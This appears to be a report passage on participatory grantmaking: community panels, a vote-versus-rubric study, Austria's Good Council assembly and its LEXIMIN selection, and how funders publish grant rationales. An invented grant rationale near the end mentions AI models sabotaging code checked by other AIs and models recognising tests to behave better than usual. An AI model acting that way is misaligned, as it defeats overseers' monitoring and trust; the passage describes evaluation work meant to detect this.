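Volunteers cannot read every application, so someone has to remove the ineligible ones. At UHAI, staff reject proposals that do not fit the fund's "criteria, values, and philosophy", which gives them a lot of discretion over what the committee sees. At Global Greengrants, only people invited by an adviser can apply, so the advisers control entry. The Dalia Association in Palestine has no formal applications. Residents present ideas at open meetings and vote on them. A funder that lets staff screen applications can limit their power by giving the panel a list of the rejected ones, with a line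 of explanation for each, and letting members reconsider any of them.

At UHAI, three members score each remaining proposal separately. The reviewers then meet to discuss the proposals and score them again. They rank them by average score, but may move up marginalised groups that narrowly missed the cut. Global Greengrants' boards also rate proposals, but then decide by consensus. At FRIDA, a worldwide fund for young feminist groups, applicants vote on one another's proposals.

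These methods can produce different winners from the same opinions. In this invented example, five panellists can fund only one of two applications, and each has given both a mark out of ten.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee drop-in | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Lunch club | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

The lunch club wins on average score. If each panellist votes only for their favourite, the drop-in wins by three votes to two. If they may vote for every project they scored 7 or above, the lunch club wins by five votes to three. Averages are also easy to manipulate. If Dan and Eve had given the drop-in 5 instead of 3, it would have averaged 7.4 and won, so two hostile members can defeat a project that the other three love by scoring it low.

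A project with one passionate supporter and four doubters loses under all of these methods. Ang and colleagues mention a trans group in Mexico City that applied to FRIDA for several years and never won the vote. Caitlin Stanton of the Urgent Action Fund, which supports women's and trans rights activists, told Gibson that participation still tends to reflect majority opinion and pass over causes that people do not yet understand well. UHAI's rule about moving groups up the list is one remedy, but it works only if the committee notices whom it has left out.

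### A test of voting against scoring

Wojcik and colleagues put the same applications through both a vote and a rubric (a scoring sheet with fixed criteria) to find out whether voting would help small organisations, which foundations tend to pass over. The applications came from a competition for projects using health data on the 500 largest US cities. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, started the competition in 2017, and the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran it.

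Charities, universities, companies and government agencies sent in 75 entries, each a one-page letter or a three-minute video. Sixty-two were eligible, including 54 letters. Staff blacked out the names in the letters so that reviewers could not favour organisations they had heard of.

For the rubric, two researchers with expertise in charities scored every entry from one to five on each of seven criteria, such as feasibility, innovation and benefit to underserved communities. Entries with above-average scores passed. For the vote, the organisers put the 54 letters up on the walls and invited 17 other staff members to stick stars on those they would recommend. A letter with three stars passed. Voters could use as many stars as they liked, talk to each other and see how others had voted. They spent an average of 27 minutes on the task.

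| Applicant's budget | Applicants | Passed the rubric | Passed the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5 million | 14 | 21% | 43% |
| $5 million to $50 million | 13 | 61% | 61% |
| Over $50 million | 29 | 55% | 41% |

In the smallest group, the difference is between three organisations and six. After allowing for region and type of organisation, small applicants scored about nine points lower than others under the rubric, a statistically significant gap on total scores that ranged from 27 to 81. Under the vote, size had no statistically significant effect.

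Ang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that small organisations were significantly less likely to pass the rubric than the vote. They found a significant effect of size under one method and not the other, but this does not prove that the methods differ, and they did not test the difference directly. A rough check using their estimates, which assumes the two reviews were independent, puts the gap between the effects of size on passing at about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold of about 2.

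The design has other weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The reviews differed in the number of judges, their expertise and whether they could talk while judging, so any of these might explain the result. Every judge worked for the Urban Institute, and none came from the communities the projects were meant to help. The study counted a charity spending $4 million a year as small, though over two-thirds of American nonprofits spend less than $500,000. Passing meant only that an applicant would go on to a full proposal, so the figures do not show who would have won a grant.

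Perhaps the most useful figure, given in a note, is the overlap between the two methods. The rubric passed 32 entries and the vote passed 29, but only 16 passed both. If the methods had chosen independently, about 15 would have. About half of the entries that passed under one method would therefore have failed under the other. A funder that publishes a panel's ranking as a measure of merit is claiming more than either method can support.

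### Conflicts of interest and the decision

The people who know most about the applicants are often their friends, colleagues or rivals. UHAI's members sign a conflict-of-interest agreement and cannot review proposals from organisations they are affiliated with. At least a third of its board must have no link to any organisation that could receive a grant. Headwaters also talks to each panellist individually, because a form covering only employers will not reveal personal feuds.

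Moukhtar Kocache of the Rawa Fund, which supports Palestinian community groups, objects that sending out the person who knows an applicant best discards the knowledge that justified having a panel. To keep that knowledge, the panel can have the member answer questions and then leave before the scoring. Two members could still quietly support each other's organisations. A funder can stop that by barring members' organisations from applying in the same round, but when the field is small, it will lose some good applicants or some good panellists.

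Camden Giving's *Outcomes from 5 Years of Participatory Grantmaking* gives good examples of what local knowledge can add. A youth service with a solid record wanted to work with young people at risk of violence. The panel, made up of young people who had faced such risks, saw that the service's work with a uniformed group would keep their peers away. Another panel rejected a plan to take women from ethnic minorities out of London to learn about becoming magistrates. Its members thought a London court was a better place to learn, and pointed out that magistrates are unpaid, which rules out many people with childcare duties or a second job. The charity chose these examples itself, and nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out, but a programme officer could easily have missed these objections.

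Deciding by consensus forces the majority to listen, but it is slow, and one stubborn member can block a decision. Scoring and ranking applications is faster and leaves a record, although Headwaters still gives its members six weeks for this step alone. But much of the delay comes from setting up a panel and waiting for its next meeting. Global Greengrants can make emergency grants quickly because its boards already exist.

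### Reporting back

Global Greengrants asks for a report after a year and accepts a video or recording if writing is difficult. The Brooklyn Community Foundation dropped its standard reports and asks grantees to talk about the problems they are facing. The funder learns what happened either way, but the panel needs to know too, or it will repeat its mistakes. UHAI's staff brief the committee on applicants' past reporting and record of accountability. This is close to a review of results, since a group that misused its last grant can lose the next one.

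A panel also owes applicants and the public an explanation of its decisions. According to Ang and colleagues, the Wikimedia Foundation publishes documents on its grant decisions and lets people discuss or appeal them, which is more than most private foundations offer outsiders. Full openness is not always safe, however. The Red Umbrella Fund, which supports sex workers' organisations, does not name its panellists because publicity could expose them to violence. Since outsiders then cannot check the panellists' connections, someone independent must do so.

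### How panels go wrong

Favouritism is hard to detect from a single funding round. Over the first three years of Camden Giving's fund for young people, more than half of the 43 awards were repeat grants to the same 11 organisations. The charity takes this as a sign of their quality, and it may be right, since three different youth panels made the awards. But it also argues that there is little point in funding a charity that already claims to serve people like the panellists if none of them has heard of it. This is a sensible test of whether a service reaches people, but it also favours established organisations.

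The Paul Ramsay Foundation in Australia, which paid for the review by Ang and colleagues, ran a programme in which ten organisations judged each other's projects. They awarded five grants of A$150,000 among themselves. The foundation then gave them another A$1 million and asked them to consider funding groups outside the programme, but they spent it on a network for six of the ten. The rules allowed this, and the network may have been worthwhile, but nobody outside the programme had a vote. A funder worried about favouritism can track the share of money going to organisations with ties to panellists, and compare the scores that connected and unconnected panellists give those organisations.

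When panel members are unpaid, parents and shift workers tend to drop out, and the panel gradually fills with charity staff whose employers let them take part during work hours. Stanton told Gibson that often the only compensation people get for their time is the chance of a grant. In that case, not paying members also creates a conflict of interest.

A panel that merely ratifies what staff have chosen is harder to detect. Headwaters' 30 years without a veto could mean that the board respects the panel, or that panellists have learned what the board will accept. A panel that nearly always follows the staff's advice is just as ambiguous. As an easy check, staff can write down their own ranking and seal it before the panel meets. If the two rankings match year after year, the panel is adding little to the choice of grants, whatever the reason. If they differ, the funder can follow up the disagreements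 later to see who was right.

### Whether panels choose better grants

Ang and colleagues searched academic databases and funders' websites and found only six academic papers on participatory grantmaking. They concluded that the evidence neither supports nor disproves the claim that it is more effective than other ways of giving. Two of the five authors had helped design and run the Paul Ramsay Foundation's programme, the review's main case study, so they had an incentive to reach a more favourable conclusion.

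The review's findings were mostly about process. In an evaluation of the programme by the Centre for Evidence and Implementation, where the review's other authors worked, almost all the organisations believed that taking part had improved their ability to tackle disadvantage. They valued the contacts they made, and most grew closer to the foundation, but they also found the process very time-consuming. On a New York panel where researchers and community groups awarded diabetes grants together, most members thought the process was fair. These are all participants' opinions, and the opinions of rejected applicants would be a harder test of trust, for the same reason that Germann and colleagues studied people who had lost.

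The evidence on reach is a little better. Camden Giving reports that people from Black or other ethnic minorities lead 70–80% of the projects it funds. It gives no figure for a similar funder without panels, so the panels' contribution is unclear. McGinnis Johnson made such a comparison and found that community boards chose only slightly smaller organisations. Neither result shows whether the grants did more good.

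Later reports make stronger claims, without much new evidence on grants. The foundation Porticus (2024) commissioned a study of participation and published it with the Closer Than You Think Collective. The study's summary claims "strong and convincing evidence" that participation makes social programmes and philanthropy more effective. The examples range from refugee aid to prisons in Brazil and Norway, and two concern participatory grantmaking. At FRIDA, most of the participating groups stressed that being included in decisions was important. In Sierra Leone, a programme called Tar Kura increased the capacity of youth organisations and involved more young people in decisions. Porticus does not compare either example with grants that staff chose, and the FRIDA finding is about how participants felt.

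In *Who Decides Where Money Goes?*, Costanza-Chock, Selvaraj and Romanowska (2025) say that communities which control money get "measurably better outcomes". They work for One Project, a funder, and the organisations profiled in the report are its grantees. The most impressive finding is that Brazilian cities that kept up participatory budgeting for more than eight years had nearly 20% lower infant mortality than cities without it. But participatory budgeting lets residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget, which pays for things like clinics and sewers, and a panel giving £10,000 to a boxing club has very different resources. Costanza-Chock and colleagues concede that the comparison between participatory grantmaking and traditional philanthropy is "understudied".

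They also write that 88% of US philanthropies believe participatory grantmaking improves outcomes, but that figure comes from Husted and colleagues and covers only large foundations that already involved outsiders.

The nearest thing to direct evidence on results comes from investment. The Australian programme copied Village Capital, which lets groups of entrepreneurs decide which of their companies receive investment. In a foreword to the review, the two co-authors who had helped to run the programme say that ten years of tracking consistently indicates that the entrepreneurs choose better than traditional venture capitalists. If so, peers can be good judges, at least where they are experts in the work and a company's later growth shows whether they chose well. Few charitable grants produce such a clear measure of success.

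About 10% of the large foundations surveyed by Husted and colleagues hand over grant decisions. They have little evidence to guide them, and few seem to be looking for it. Only 30% of the foundations that used any form of participation evaluated the results, and most of the rest had no interest in doing so. One foundation leader said that "the benefit of their insight and diversity is self-evident". The practice has continued to spread. In 2021 six funders launched a $5.7 million fund in Detroit in which community leaders and foundation representatives decide the grants together. In 2023 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott announced a $250 million open call in which applicants would rate one another before an outside panel judged the best.

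A fund of moderate size could produce better evidence than any of these reports. It could divide its eligible applications at random, let a panel choose from one half and staff from the other, and pay an outside team to assess the grants a few years later without knowing who had picked them. With 20 grants a year on each side, it would take several rounds to detect anything but a large difference. The fund would also have to decide at the start what counts as a good result, and the panel and staff may well disagree about that.

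## Giving a citizens' assembly money to allocate

A community grant panel depends on people who already know the field, whereas a citizens' assembly mostly seats people who don't and tries to make up for it with time and teaching. Governments have run many assemblies, usually for advice, but *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) describes a privately organised, nationwide one as a novelty in 2024. That year the Good Council for Redistribution, made up of 50 Austrian residents, gave away €25 million of one woman's inheritance.

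The woman was Marlene Engelhorn, a descendant of the founder of the chemicals company BASF. She said she had done nothing to earn the money and had won a "birth lottery", according to the BBC's *Citizens group decides fate of heiress' fortune* (2024). Austria has had no inheritance tax since 2008, and Engelhorn had already co-founded taxmenow, a group of wealthy heirs who campaign for higher taxes on wealth. She asked the Council to start a debate about the distribution of wealth in Austria and to distribute the €25 million. *Über Reichtum berichten* (Theine, Verita and Gartiser, 2025), a study of how the media covered the Council, reports that this was about 90% of her fortune by her own account.

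### The terms and the invitations

Engelhorn paid the money into a trust account before the members met, which made their decisions binding, and she stayed out of the discussions. The rules let the members fund anything except unconstitutional or inhumane causes, profit-making organisations, political parties, and themselves or people close to them.

The organisers recruited members in two stages. They first drew 10,000 people aged 16 or over at random from the national register of residents and posted each an invitation. Of these, 1,424 (14.2%) registered, compared with the 5% or so that experience with other assemblies had suggested. The rate might have been higher if fewer people had suspected a scam. Four of the ten members whom researchers later interviewed had suspected fraud and looked the Council up before replying.

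Graduates' share of the people who registered was more than twice their share of the Austrian population, while for people who had left school at the minimum age it was well under half. The table gives Haselmayer's figures for some of the groups. The last column divides the seats by the volunteers.

| Group | Volunteers, relative to share of population | Number of volunteers | Seats for an exact match | Average chance of a seat |
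|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 2.27 | 502 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Compulsory schooling only | 0.38 | 126 | 12 | 9.5% |
| Aged 30–44 | 1.46 | 503 | 12 | 2.4% |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.60 | 267 | 16 | 6.0% |
| Thinks Austrian wealth distribution unfair | 1.15 | 1,231 | 38 | 3.1% |
| Thinks it fair | 0.55 | 191 | 12 | 6.3% |

A simple random draw from these volunteers would probably have produced a Council with about 18 graduates instead of 8. So the organisers set quotas on nine traits: gender, age, education, employment, region, how urban their home area was, country of birth, income, and whether they thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed.

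### How LEXIMIN fills the seats

Organisers can easily meet quotas for one trait by holding a separate draw for each group. Quotas for nine traits are much harder to meet, because each person counts towards nine quotas at once. The Council's nine traits had 35 categories in total, which can combine in 129,600 ways, and there were only 50 seats. Many panels may meet all the quotas, but some volunteers fit into far more of them than others. If organisers choose among these panels carelessly, some volunteers could have almost no chance of a seat.

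LEXIMIN, an algorithm that Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021, deals with this problem. It finds a set of panels that all meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability. These probabilities give the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat as high a chance as the quotas allow, then do the same for the next lowest, and so on. A random draw using these probabilities then picks one panel.

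Suppose a two-seat panel needs one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one person under 45 and one aged 45 or over. Seven people volunteer. A younger graduate can sit only with an older non-graduate, and there are two of each, so they make four possible pairs. An older graduate can sit only with a younger non-graduate, and there are two older graduates but only one younger non-graduate, so they make two more pairs.

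The simplest method is to draw one of the six pairs at random. This meets the quotas, but each older graduate appears in only one pair and so is half as likely to be chosen as anyone else. LEXIMIN instead gives a probability of 1/4 to each pair that includes an older graduate and 1/8 to each of the others.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance if all six pairs are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
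|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Older non-graduates | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Older graduates | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Young non-graduate | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The lowest chance rises from 1/6 to 1/4, the highest possible. The young non-graduate still has twice the chance of anyone else, because an older graduate can get a seat only if the young non-graduate gets the other one. LEXIMIN makes chances as equal as the quotas permit, but large differences can remain. In the real Council, a volunteer with only compulsory schooling was on average six times as likely as a graduate to be selected.

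The Council's make-up closely matched that of Austria's population, differing by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the 35 categories. The organisers also chose 15 alternates and needed two of them, because one member dropped out before the first weekend and another soon after it.

### Six weekends in Salzburg

The Council met between March and June 2024. Eight moderators ran the meetings, and the organisers provided interpreters, childcare and assistance for disabled members.

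Members spent much of the first two weekends listening to lectures by experts on the distribution of wealth in Austria and by the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser on theories of justice. They agreed to decide by consent, which is easier to reach than consensus because a proposal passes unless somebody raises a serious objection. Members with milder doubts can put them on record, and the Council also let members record a serious objection without blocking the proposal.

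Members then divided into six topic groups: education and media, housing, participation and rights, environment and climate, health and social affairs, and economic policy and extreme wealth. Eight more experts briefed the groups on the third weekend, and members drew up criteria for recipients. In May they researched organisations, asked outside experts how charities use their money, and worked out how much to give each recipient and for how long.

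Each group could allocate up to €4 million. On the final weekend, the groups agreed grants worth €21.34 million, leaving about €3.5 million. Members split into pairs and gave this away the same evening, with each pair choosing projects its members personally liked, based on what they had heard that day. If all 25 pairs had an equal share, each gave away about €140,000.

Letting pairs give money away gave a chance to projects with only a few passionate supporters. Community panels tend to reject such projects. But the pairs chose at the end of a long day, apparently without having to persuade anyone else.

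The members also looked for recipients themselves. The conservation charity Naturschutzbund (2024) said that its grant came as a surprise. This spares charities the work of applying and volunteers the work of reading hundreds of proposals. But members can only choose organisations that they, or the experts advising them, can find, so a small group with a good idea and a poor website would have done better with an open call.

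### Who received the money

The Council funded 77 organisations, although Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) gives the number as 80. The average grant was about €325,000. Recipients included eight street newspapers, women's shelters, the national association of deaf people and a lobby group for migrant care workers. A charity that gives a wooden recorder to every child starting school in the province of Salzburg got enough to keep its programmes going for two years.

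The largest grant was almost certainly €1.6 million. The BBC reports that it went to Naturschutzbund, and Research Live's *Citizens determine how to spend heiress’s wealth following deliberative project* and The Local's *Austrian heiress’s €25 million giveaway finalised* give the same figure. The Irish Times says the largest grant was €1.07 million to Attac Austria, which campaigns against neoliberal economic policy. It probably had the correct sum for Attac but overlooked the bigger grant. Euronews' *Austrian heiress lets fifty citizens decide who will have her 25 million* (2024) names two more recipients of over €1 million: Neunerhaus, which helps homeless people, and the Momentum Institute, a left-wing think tank. These four organisations therefore received more than €4.6 million, nearly a fifth of the fund.

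The Council arranged to pay most of the grants over several years. Naturschutzbund, for example, will use its money over four years to buy and lease land with rare habitats. But the Council finished its work in June 2024, so unlike a standing community panel, it will not review the results. A funder copying the model would need to recall the members later to review the grants, or have someone else do it.

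### What it cost

Each of the 50 members received €1,200 per weekend for six weekends, or €360,000 in total. This is equal to 1.44% of the fund, or roughly €4,700 per recipient. The alternates received €240 for each of the first three weekends, which added at most €10,800. Almost all of the €25 million went to recipients, so Engelhorn seems to have paid most of the running costs in addition to that sum.

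Besides paying members, the organisers had to cover travel, hotels, meals, moderators, interpreters, childcare, a project team, a photographer and a film crew. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, a much larger government assembly with 150 members, had a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. At that rate, the Good Council would have cost €1.8 million, about 7% of the fund. This is only a rough estimate, because the French assembly met for longer and paid its members less.

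Most of these costs depend on the number of members and meetings, and hardly change with the sum the assembly allocates. Paying the same 50 people to allocate €1 million would have used up 36% of it, not counting hotels. So assemblies suit large funds, or decisions about strategy that will direct a lot of later spending. They also take time. More than five months passed between the press conference that launched the Council and the announcement of the grants.

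The high pay is the easiest cost to question. Austria's national climate assembly had paid its members €100 per weekend, less than the Good Council gave its alternates, and its response rate was less than half the Council's. But the Council also had international press coverage and €25 million to give away, so nobody can tell how much of the gap was due to pay. About 43% of the members said money was an important reason for taking part. Haselmayer found that money mattered more to volunteers who were unemployed or less interested in politics, groups that assemblies struggle to attract. One member admitted coming mainly for the free trips to Salzburg, but later became interested in the subject.

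### What the members thought of it

The Council commissioned a survey of its members from Foresight, the research company that had run the selection. Haselmayer and Schindler (2024), in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, report that 39 of the 50 members answered the questionnaire after the final weekend, and 37 of those (95%) called the Council a good or very good thing. The eleven who did not answer may have been less happy, but even if all of them disliked the Council, 74% of the members approved of it.

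About 15% of those who answered said the discussions had changed their minds, and another 46% said this was partly true. This suggests that many members reconsidered the views they arrived with, although the question didn't cover what they had changed their minds about. Roughly a fifth thought some members had too much influence. About 40% would have liked, at least to some extent, to hear different experts.

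The researchers also interviewed ten members in the second half of May, before the final decisions. Most spoke warmly about the atmosphere, but one said it had become rougher as the decisions about money approached. This member described members trading votes by praising each other's proposals and then asking for support in return.

Vote trading can be useful. If one member cares deeply about a women's shelter and another about a football club, a deal lets both fund what matters most to them. But the money is not theirs, and a deal can get two projects funded that most of the Council would have rejected on their merits.

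Two other members described the same topic group in opposite ways. One thought it worked harmoniously because everyone had done the research and largely agreed. The other said that a dominant member had proposed organisations with little connection to the topic, and that tired colleagues had approved them without objecting. A weakness of the consent rule is that a proposal passes if nobody has the energy to object, and this can look much the same as real agreement.

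In a different dispute, two members insisted on a project that the rest of their group doubted. After a long discussion, which by all accounts the moderator handled well, they compromised on a much smaller grant. This ended the dispute, but it isn't obviously good grantmaking, because the group either wasted the smaller sum or gave a worthwhile project too little.

### An experiment on the members

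Members can be satisfied with an assembly without it changing how they think. To test for such a change, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared members with more than a thousand people who had wanted to take part but weren't chosen in the lottery. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

They compared members, volunteers who were not selected, and a sample of 1,002 Austrian residents. The difference between members and unselected volunteers shows the effect of taking part, while the difference between unselected volunteers and the resident sample shows what sort of people volunteer. LEXIMIN had not given every volunteer the same chance of selection, so the researchers also adjusted for traits such as age, education and income. Their main results, on scales from 0 to 1, were as follows.

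| Outcome | Unlucky volunteers compared with the public | Members compared with unlucky volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the richest 1%'s share of wealth | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Agreeing with the group's most popular tax design | +0.11 | +0.41 |
| Supporting wealth and inheritance taxes | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Wanting a more equal distribution of wealth | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Taking part in politics | +0.11 | −0.10 |
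| Feeling able to influence politics | +0.02 | −0.05 |

After six weekends on the subject, just over 40% of members chose the right range for the share of wealth that the richest 1% own, compared with about 15% of the volunteers who were not selected. Members still knew more eight months later. However, most members got the answer wrong, and the "right" answer is open to dispute. The researchers counted 40–49% as correct, but their paper also cites another widely used series that puts the figure at about 30%. Some of the gain may therefore come from members remembering which estimate the speakers had used.

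The largest effect was on agreement. Among members, 87% favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million, and 77% favoured the same exemption for an inheritance tax. Discussion may have led them to a sensible compromise, or they may have simply settled on the proposal they were given, since the Council's website had presented the €1 million exemption from the start and members heard about it repeatedly. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of information, discussion and persuasion.

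Taking part made no difference to members' overall support for the two taxes. Support had little room to rise, because the volunteers who were not selected already scored 0.93 out of 1. Members also didn't feel more able to influence politics, and if anything felt slightly less able. The apparent fall in political activity disappeared when the researchers accounted for how active people had been before the Council met.

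This last result is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons of assembly members. In the survey of members alone, the share active in a party, association or citizens' group rose from 8% to 32%. Haselmayer and Schindler took this as a sign that the Council could draw people into politics, but warned that their design couldn't prove it. The experiment, which had a comparison group, found no such effect. Austria held two national votes in 2024, and people outside the Council may also have become more active.

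At most 38 members answered the questions behind each result, so the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. The researchers also had ties to the Council. Disslbacher gave one of the first weekend's two lectures on wealth in Austria and led the study that later measured what members had learned about it. Haselmayer worked for the company that selected the members. Registering the hypotheses in advance reduces the risk of bias, but an outside team would have been better.

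The most important finding for a funder may be that quotas did not remove all the bias in who volunteers. They gave the Council the right number of women, pensioners and graduates, and the right balance of opinion on whether wealth was fairly distributed, but members still supported wealth and inheritance taxes more than the public did, by 0.14 on the scale. People who answer a letter about inequality tend to care about inequality, and a quota can only correct for traits the organisers thought to ask about. A vaguer invitation might attract a more ordinary mix of people, but it would be less honest about what they were agreeing to do.

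An assembly might still win the trust of outsiders if they know how it works. Theine and colleagues studied 26 German-language media outlets and found that journalists seldom reported on the Council's democratic procedure or membership. They more readily used the Council to discuss the dangers of concentrated wealth.

None of this research tests whether the 77 grants did more good than the grants a foundation's staff would have made with the same money. Testing this would require a comparison like the one suggested for community panels.

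### Work abroad and future risks

Funders of neglected catastrophic risks will want to know whether the Council gave anything to people in other countries or to preventing future disasters. Theine et al. and press reports name about half of the recipients. Nearly all of those named work mainly within Austria. The clearest exception is the Tax Justice Network, an international campaign against tax avoidance, which the news site Kontrast.at (2024) lists as a recipient. Attac Austria, another recipient, also belongs to an international movement.

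The work of several recipients has long-term benefits. Naturschutzbund protects land permanently by buying it, and the Council funded at least two organisations working on climate change. The smallest grant, €40,000, was for data-based reporting on the climate. None of the named recipients works mainly on pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI.

The members' choices don't show that ordinary people are indifferent to such risks, because Engelhorn had asked them about something else. The Council's name refers to giving wealth back to the society that produced it, in this case Austria. The opening lectures were about inequality. The members then divided their work into six topics, each with its own budget, and none of the topics obviously covered preventing a global catastrophe. Even the pairs who spent the last €3.5 million based their choices on presentations from those six groups.

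The rules did allow grants for such work. The health group could have paid for pandemic preparedness, for example, so the list suggests that people with a free choice don't usually go looking for distant risks that nobody has mentioned to them. But 50 researchers on catastrophic risk, given the same invitation, lectures and groups, would probably also have given most of the money to Austrian charities, because that was the task. If so, one can't tell from the list whether the Council's members cared a great deal about catastrophic risks or had never thought about them.

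## Publishing the reasons for grants

A funder can start publishing its reasons with its next grant, while a panel or an assembly takes months to set up. How much outsiders learn depends on what the funder writes, and many published grant descriptions give no reasons.

### What a useful rationale contains

Suppose a foundation gives $600,000 to Harbour Evals, an invented nonprofit that tests AI systems. It might publish this:

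> We are giving Harbour Evals $600,000 over two years for research on AI oversight. Harbour Evals is a nonprofit working to make advanced AI safer. The grant is part of our AI risk programme.

Nobody could argue with this, because there is nothing in it to argue with. A more useful version would be:

> AI companies increasingly use one AI system to check code that another has written. If the checker misses deliberate sabotage, staff may not notice that a model is working against them. Harbour Evals will plant 500 known flaws in real software and count how many the checkers find. Its founders built a similar test for a bank, and no AI company pays for its work. We also considered a university group that would have cost half as much but could not start until autumn 2027. Our main doubt is that models may recognise the test and behave better than usual. One of the three people who discussed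 the grant thought this was reason enough to refuse it. The colleague who investigated Harbour Evals once shared a flat with a founder, so someone else made the decision. We think there is a 60% chance that by December 2028 this work will lead at least one AI company to change how it checks code, and a 25% chance that the project will produce nothing usable. We will report on both predictions in January 2029.

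The longer version gives the problem, the case for this recipient, a rejected alternative, the main doubt, a conflict of interest, a forecast and a promise to report later. Each gives an outsider something to check. For example, an engineer may know that models recognise such tests, and a rival may know of an AI company that already pays Harbour Evals.

The foundation should write all this before it makes the grant, because afterwards it will be tempted to think it had expected whatever happened. The forecast also has to be about something that matters. A forecast that "Harbour Evals will publish a report" would almost certainly come true, even if nobody read it.

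A single forecast that a grant has a 60% chance of success can't be proved wrong. But if the foundation makes the same forecast for 50 grants, about 30 should succeed, and chance alone would seldom push the number below 23 or above 37. If only 15 succeed, the foundation is overrating its grants. With five grants, anything from one success to five would be unsurprising. These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently, which is wrong if a change of government could cause a dozen policy projects to fail.

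### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a test of fair decisions in the late 1990s, for American health insurers that had to refuse to pay for some treatments. People disagree about whether to spend limited money on one patient's last-chance cancer drug or on physiotherapy for hundreds, and no formula settles the matter. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what an insurer must do for patients to have good grounds to accept a refusal as fair, even if they still think it mistaken. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

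1. **Publicity:** the insurer publishes its decisions and its reasons for them.
2. **Relevance:** fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money. The version in Wikipedia's *Accountability for reasonableness* refers to the goals and values of everyone with a stake, including patients and healthcare providers.
3. **Revision and appeal:** patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
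4. **Enforcement:** a regulator, or the insurers themselves, make sure that the other three conditions hold.

The foundation that paid for a sea wall and published a careful account of its reasons meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, since even people in the next town would agree that protecting homes from floods is a relevant reason. It fails the other two because nobody has to answer the residents' calculation and nobody can make the foundation hear an appeal, so publication alone satisfies at most half of the test.

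An appeal doesn't have to delay a grant. A foundation could pay the first instalment at once, then have someone who had no part in the decision review any objections before it pays the second. The Wikimedia Foundation already lets people appeal its grant decisions.

Meeting all four conditions would still not make a funder fully accountable, because enforcement would only make it follow the procedure. A funder that publishes its reasons and hears every appeal can keep funding bad projects without penalty. Staszewski (2012) argues that elections do not hold officials accountable for specific policy decisions either. If so, critics who want a foundation penalized for each bad grant are asking for more than voters can do to a government, though voters can remove a government for its whole record. Many researchers think that transparency in public services achieves less, and doesn't last as long,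 when nobody can impose a sanction. *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) assesses the evidence for this belief using 11 earlier reviews and 35 cases.

The most serious objection to the framework is that the relevance condition rules out too little. Fair-minded people accept many reasons as relevant and disagree about how much each should count. A funder can defend one grant on the grounds that the problem is huge and the next on the grounds that it is neglected, and both reasons will meet the condition. It could probably have defended the opposite choices just as well.

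Daniels and Sabin have a good reply: published decisions build up like case law. An insurer that refused a drug last year because the trials were too small has to refuse a similar drug this year or explain the difference. Over time, this limits which reasons it can give. The reply works only if the insurer publishes enough detail for people to compare cases and they can cite old cases in an appeal. A funder that publishes only three sentences on each grant doesn't give people enough detail to use its decisions as precedents.

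The framework also fits foundations less well than insurers. An insurer's members pay into a common pool for a purpose they share, whereas the public never agreed with an AI risk funder on what its money is for. Someone can reasonably think that preventing malaria deaths now matters more than slightly reducing the chance of extinction. The funder can avoid this problem by counting a reason as relevant if it fits the published strategy. Outsiders can then check each grant against the strategy, but the test doesn't cover the choice of cause.

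### What AI risk funders publish

Coefficient Giving used to explain its grants much more fully than it does now. Until September 2016, the organisation, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, published in-depth write-ups of most grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*. Its co-founder announced the change in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky 2016). He promised detailed accounts of many grants, but no longer by default, and preferred the word "openness" because "transparency" suggested that the organisation would explain everything.

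The change also separated the published reasons from the ones staff acted on. Programme officers had previously written one document both to recommend a grant internally and to explain it to the public. Under the later procedure, described in Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, communications staff drafted the public text after the grant was approved, the investigator checked it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. This freed specialists to do other work, but readers could no longer assume that the published reasons were the ones that had led to the grant.

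The public texts became very short. For a $10.7 million grant in 2022 to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Open Philanthropy published two sentences, one on the grant's size, length and general purpose and one on what Redwood does. In mid-2025 it stopped writing even these summaries for most grants. Each fund now has a database containing the vast majority of its grants, usually added within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The organisation still chooses some grants to explain in its posts, such as the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

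The Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund that began in 2017, went through a similar change. Its *May 2021* payout report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) covered 27 grants worth $1.65 million. The fund warned applicants that many of its reports were very detailed, and showed grantees the reports before publishing them (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Its managers later moved to a database with one-line summaries, because long reports took time away from evaluating grants and came out late. By 2024 they explained only some grants. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) chose examples to help donors decide whether to give, including $40,680 for a student's university tuition.

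The fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with a new team and about $1 million. EA Funds, which runs it, promises to be "transparent by default", with a public database and quarterly reports that explain representative grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026.

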